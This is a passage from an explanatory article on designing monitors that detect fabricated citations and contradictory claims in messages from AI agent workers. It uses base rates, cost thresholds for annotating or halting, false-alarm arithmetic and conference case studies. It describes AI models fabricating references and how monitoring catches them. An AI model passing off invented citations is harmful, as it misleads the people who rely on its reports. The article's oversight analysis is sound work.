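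The real share of affected papers is lower than 11% if some papers contain several fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). If these papers had reference lists of average length, about 1% of the other references in an affected paper were also fabricated, almost 300 times the overall rate. A monitor that confirms one fabricated reference should therefore check the worker's other references more closely.

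The share of papers found to have fabricated citations also depends on who is counting. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025, counting real titles with substantially wrong authors as hallucinated. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted that year, or 1.1%. An analysis of three other computer science conferences, reported in Nature (2026), found at least one suspect citation in 2.6% of the 2025 papers, up from 0.3% in 2024.

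### Why agent traffic may differ

No author has checked the references in agent messages, and raw model output can contain far more fabricated references than published papers do. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated 19.9% to 91.4% of their references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, the fabricated share ranged from none of 47 citations for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, to 13 of 39 for DeepSeek. The reviewers counted every article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated, so the higher figures may include some real articles.

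Agents that search before they write should fabricate fewer citations than the models in those experiments, although search-assisted systems from 2024 and 2025 still cited some invented web addresses. If a program inserts the references from retrieved records, the fabrication rate should be close to zero. Rates can also differ widely between workers, which a single base rate doesn't show, and the base rate changes whenever someone replaces a model or a tool.

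A team can estimate its own rate by correcting for false alarms, much as Zhao and colleagues did. If the checker flags a share *q* of all citations, then

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a checker with the scores above flags 17.6% of citations, the implied base rate of errors is 2%. When errors are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 17% on the team's own citations instead of 16.1%, the same share of flags would imply a base rate of 0.8%. Having people check a random sample, including citations that the checker passed, is safer.

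### What each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that a particular citation is fabricated, given all the evidence so far. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, and let *M* be how much more the team loses by missing an error than by catching it. Flagging the citation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

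which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends on what the monitor does with a flag. Suppose a missed fabrication causes an hour of rework. An unnecessary note on a message wastes one minute of the lead's time, so the monitor should annotate whenever *p* is above 1/61, or 1.6%. Halting the team unnecessarily wastes an hour, so the monitor should halt only when *p* is above 50%. At a base rate of 2%, a flag from the checker above raises *p* to 10%, which justifies a note but not a halt.

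The table shows the total cost for 10,000 citations if the monitor responds to every flag in the same way.

| Response | Hours lost at a 2% base rate | Hours lost at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 200 | 1,000 |
| Annotate | 43 | 108 |
| Halt | 1,595 | 1,533 |

With these weights for false alarms and missed errors, halting at every flag would be worse than having no monitor, even if 10% of citations were fabricated. It would become better than having no monitor once about 15% were fabricated.

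A note helps only if the lead acts on it. If the lead follows up one note in five, a note saves an average of 12 minutes per fabricated citation instead of 60, and the threshold rises from 1.6% to 7.7% (1/13). False alarms can also make later notes less useful, because a lead that keeps checking flagged citations and finding them genuine has reason to ignore the next note.

The harm from a missed error varies even more, because some citations support the main conclusion and others are incidental. Researchers disagree about how much that difference should matter for published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, since authors are responsible for everything in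 it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would base the decision on the citation's role in supporting the results. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, also thinks a correction may be enough if one or two incidental references are fabricated.

For a team of agents, the cost rule favours Resnik's approach. The monitor's purpose is usually to prevent damage rather than to punish a worker, and the claim record can show what depends on a citation. Suppose the lead has cancelled a safety search based on the claim that the trial enrolled 412 patients, and correcting this later would take 20 hours. The threshold for halting then falls from 50% to 1/21, or 4.8%, so a flag with a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify halting.

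Another limit is how many flags people can check. In the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.476 and a false positive rate of 0.050. If 2% of 10,000 citations were fabricated, Gemini would raise about 585 flags and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1,761.

| Flags that people can check | Fabrications found with Claude | Fabrications found with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 200, chosen at random | 21 | 33 |
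| All of them | 183 | 95 |

Gemini is the better choice if people have little time, and Claude is better if they can check everything. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend a low false positive rate when errors are rare and reviewers are busy, and high recall when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm or when a later review can filter out the false alarms.

### False alarms over many comparisons

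Contradiction checks produce more false alarms than citation checks because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims. If nearly all pairs are compatible, a program that compares every pair among *n* claims should expect about

f × n(n − 1) / 2

false alarms. For 200 claims, there are 19,900 pairs, and a false positive rate of only 1% gives about 199 false alarms. For 400 claims, it gives about 798.

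Comparing more pairs of claims tends to raise more false alarms, even when the number of real contradictions stays the same. Checking every pair among 200 claims takes 19,900 comparisons. If 20 of those pairs are contradictory, and the program finds 18 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, about 8% of its flags are correct. To keep false alarms from outnumbering correct flags, it would have to wrongly flag less than 0.1% of the other pairs.

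Comparing each claim only with the ten most similar earlier ones reduces the total to fewer than 2,000 comparisons and about 20 false alarms, assuming the false positive rate stays at 1%. That assumption is optimistic because similar claims are usually about the same topic, and judges are most likely to report a false contradiction between such claims. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate on pairs selected this way, not on random pairs.

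Even a single message can trigger a false alarm by chance. If a message contains 20 claims and the monitor compares each with ten others, the monitor makes 200 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A monitor that held a message after any alarm would hold almost every long report.

False alarms often come in groups. If the monitor drops the word "planned" when it records an enrolment figure, that entry may conflict with every correct figure for the same trial. Grouping the alarms by claim would let the monitor send the worker one question about the figure instead of ten separate warnings.

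### Combining checks

A monitor can combine two checks by flagging a citation when either check does, which raises recall and the false positive rate, or only when both do, which lowers them. The table uses a base rate of 2% and two checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| Flag if either check does | 99% | 30% | 6% |
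| Flag only if both do, independent errors | 84% | 3% | 40% |
| Flag only if both do, errors correlated at 0.4 | 87% | 8% | 18% |

The correlation in the last row, which is close to the average that Kohli measured among nine language model judges, removes most of the gain in precision. A second check is worth more if it uses different evidence. For example, a missing tool receipt and a failed database search are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two models judging the same reference.

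The *Lancet* audit filtered out false alarms in a strict sequence. The program flagged a reference if its details didn't match the record for its identifier. It then dropped flags caused by faulty extraction, and a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dropped those that appeared to reflect only formatting differences, such as a reference that shortened a real title and abbreviated "intellectual disabilities" to "ID". Finally, the program searched four databases and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them listed it.

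Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts and found a precision of 91%, which is high for a label that only about one reference in 24,000 receives. This implies that the full sequence of steps mislabelled about four references in a million. But a fabricated reference is missed if any step lets it through, and nobody measured how often this happened. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter also lacks considerable detail about its methods.

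A sequence of checks can instead pass only undecided cases to the next step, as the two-stage system did on HALLMARK. A model that raises too many false alarms then can't flag references that the first step has already confirmed.

### Abstention and human review

An undecided verdict is useful only if the monitor treats it as undecided. Kim and colleagues' rule-based checker abstained on 14% of references. Its false positive rate was 5% when those references were counted as genuine and 14% when they were counted as fabricated. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of orthodontic advice from five language models, counting failed lookups as missing sources raised the measured prevalence of hallucinated citations from 74.2% to 89.8%, even though those searches had never finished and so were not evidence against the citations.

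A language model can also abstain when its confidence is low. When Kim and colleagues excluded the tenth of references on which each model was least confident, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate fell from 15% to 10% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 16% to 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate stayed at 70%, because its confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong. Abstaining on a tenth of 10,000 citations, however, leaves 1,000 that need another check.

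Human reviewers can remove most false alarms, but they can't catch the errors the checker missed if they see only the flagged citations. Reviewing flags also takes a lot of time. At three minutes per flag, the 1,761 flags in the first example would take 88 hours, 79 of them spent on genuine citations. It makes sense to have another program open the sources first and to reserve human review for cases that remain unclear and could do serious harm.

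### What conferences found

Scientific conferences have run automated citation checkers on thousands of papers, but no one has published results from a comparable deployment on messages between agents. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. Its program extracted the references and looked for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers report "a significant false positive rate" without giving a number. One cause was that authors had translated the titles of foreign-language papers into English, so the search found no match.

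ICLR therefore had people check the program's results before rejecting papers based on them. Area chairs, who oversee the review of a group of papers, checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references without further review, but let authors appeal. It rejected 779 submissions without further review for violations of all kinds, and hasn't said how many of these had false references.

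So much review was necessary because each paper contains many references. Even if a program wrongly flagged only one genuine reference in 1,000, a paper with 40 references would have a 4% chance of a false flag. At that rate, checking 19,525 papers would lead to false accusations against the authors in more than 750 cases.

A smaller scan by GPTZero gives some idea of its checker's precision. The company checked 300 of the ICLR submissions, flagged 90, and then listed 50 in which a person had confirmed a hallucinated citation. At least 56% of the flagged papers were therefore correctly flagged, and the share is higher if the company hadn't confirmed every case. These figures are the company's own, but they are hard to reconcile with the 47% false positive rate that Shi and colleagues measured for GPTZero on references from real papers. At that rate, almost every paper in the scan would have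 been flagged. The tool, its settings or the definition of an error must have differed between the two tests.

ACL ran its check in 2026, after it had accepted the papers. A program flagged possible problems, and experts reviewed every flagged citation. They confirmed references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers, although reviewers had already caught many others. The organisers rejected these papers, by which time some authors may have booked travel. ACL's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process. Checking before review would have found the same errors with less disruption for everyone.

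EMNLP, another language technology conference, attached heavier penalties. In its *Call for Main Conference Papers*, it warned that it might reject submissions with hallucinated citations and exclude all their authors from the conference. According to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a report on the organisers' later statement, EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. A paper had to meet one of two conditions:

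- It cited at least one title that didn't exist.
- It had at least three references in which half or more of the authors were wrong.

The higher bar for author errors greatly reduces false accusations. Suppose a checker wrongly reports an author error in 1% of genuine references, and these mistakes are independent. A paper with 40 genuine references then has a 33% chance of at least one false report, but less than a 1% chance of three or more. EACL 2027, the conference of the ACL's European chapter, will run GPTZero's checker on every reference, and senior committee members will verify the flags.

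None of these conferences has published the recall of its checker, so nobody knows how many false references it missed. They do know the harm a mistaken rejection causes, so they all have people review flags before imposing a penalty. A monitor could follow EMNLP's example without a committee by sending a note after one doubtful author list and suspending a worker only after several.
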